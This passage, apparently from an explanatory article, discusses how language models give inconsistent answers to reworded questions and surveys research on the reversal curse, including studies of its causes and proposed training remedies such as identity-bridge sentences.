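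Their counts need some care because they treat a one-point difference like a fifty-point one, and because one of their "equivalent" pairs asks whether courts will block a set of postal voting restrictions and whether courts will strike them down. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen2.5-32B's answers of 70 and 60 per cent may be coherent. Even so, the difference between asking in one chat and asking in several is too large to dismiss. When its earlier answer is in the same chat, a model can match the next one to it if it recognises that the questions are related. But most users ask only one version of a question, so the number they get depends on the wording they chose.

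### The reversal curse

Freedman and Toni compare their findings to an older failure, the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. Language models that had learned "A is B" in training often couldn't answer "who is B?". For example, a model might learn that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone but be unable to name Mary Stone's husband. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), part of the reason is that the models with this problem predict text from left to right. Training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" teaches them to produce "Mary Stone" after "Tom Smith", but gives them no direct practice at producing "Tom Smith" after "Mary Stone".

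Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, offer a deeper explanation. People who read about the host of the 2024 Summer Olympics, and later about the political centre of the French Revolution, connect both descriptions to Paris. Wang and Sun conjecture that a transformer, the standard type of language model, doesn't make this kind of connection. On their account, it forms one representation of Mary Stone when it reads her name and another when it predicts her name, and doesn't bind the two.

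They tested this by training small transformers on invented facts. When each person had a single fixed symbol, wherever they appeared in the sentence, the models learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction. They scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranked first. When each person instead had an artificial two-token name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy was 0 per cent.

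Wang and Sun then built a model that predicts its own internal representation of the next person instead of the person's name, and it learned to reverse many of the facts. It did worse when many people shared part of a name, because learning about one person disturbed what it had stored about the others. Giving each name its own place in memory largely solved this. But Wang and Sun warn that this remedy relies on different names standing for different things, and would hinder learning where two names mean the same thing.

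In February 2026, *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) described a simpler remedy, which was to add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, yet they raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversed questions from almost zero to 50 per cent. So a model that predicts from left to right can learn to reverse facts without being trained on the reversed versions.

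A model may answer reversed questions correctly without having connected the two directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied remedies for failure on such questions that hide words in a sentence and train the model to fill them in. These worked only if the model had to predict the first name as well as the second. The researchers also examined the models' internal representations and found little sign of a single stored fact. The two directions looked like separate entries, so a model may name both Tom Smith's wife and Mary Stone's husband without representing them as one marriage.
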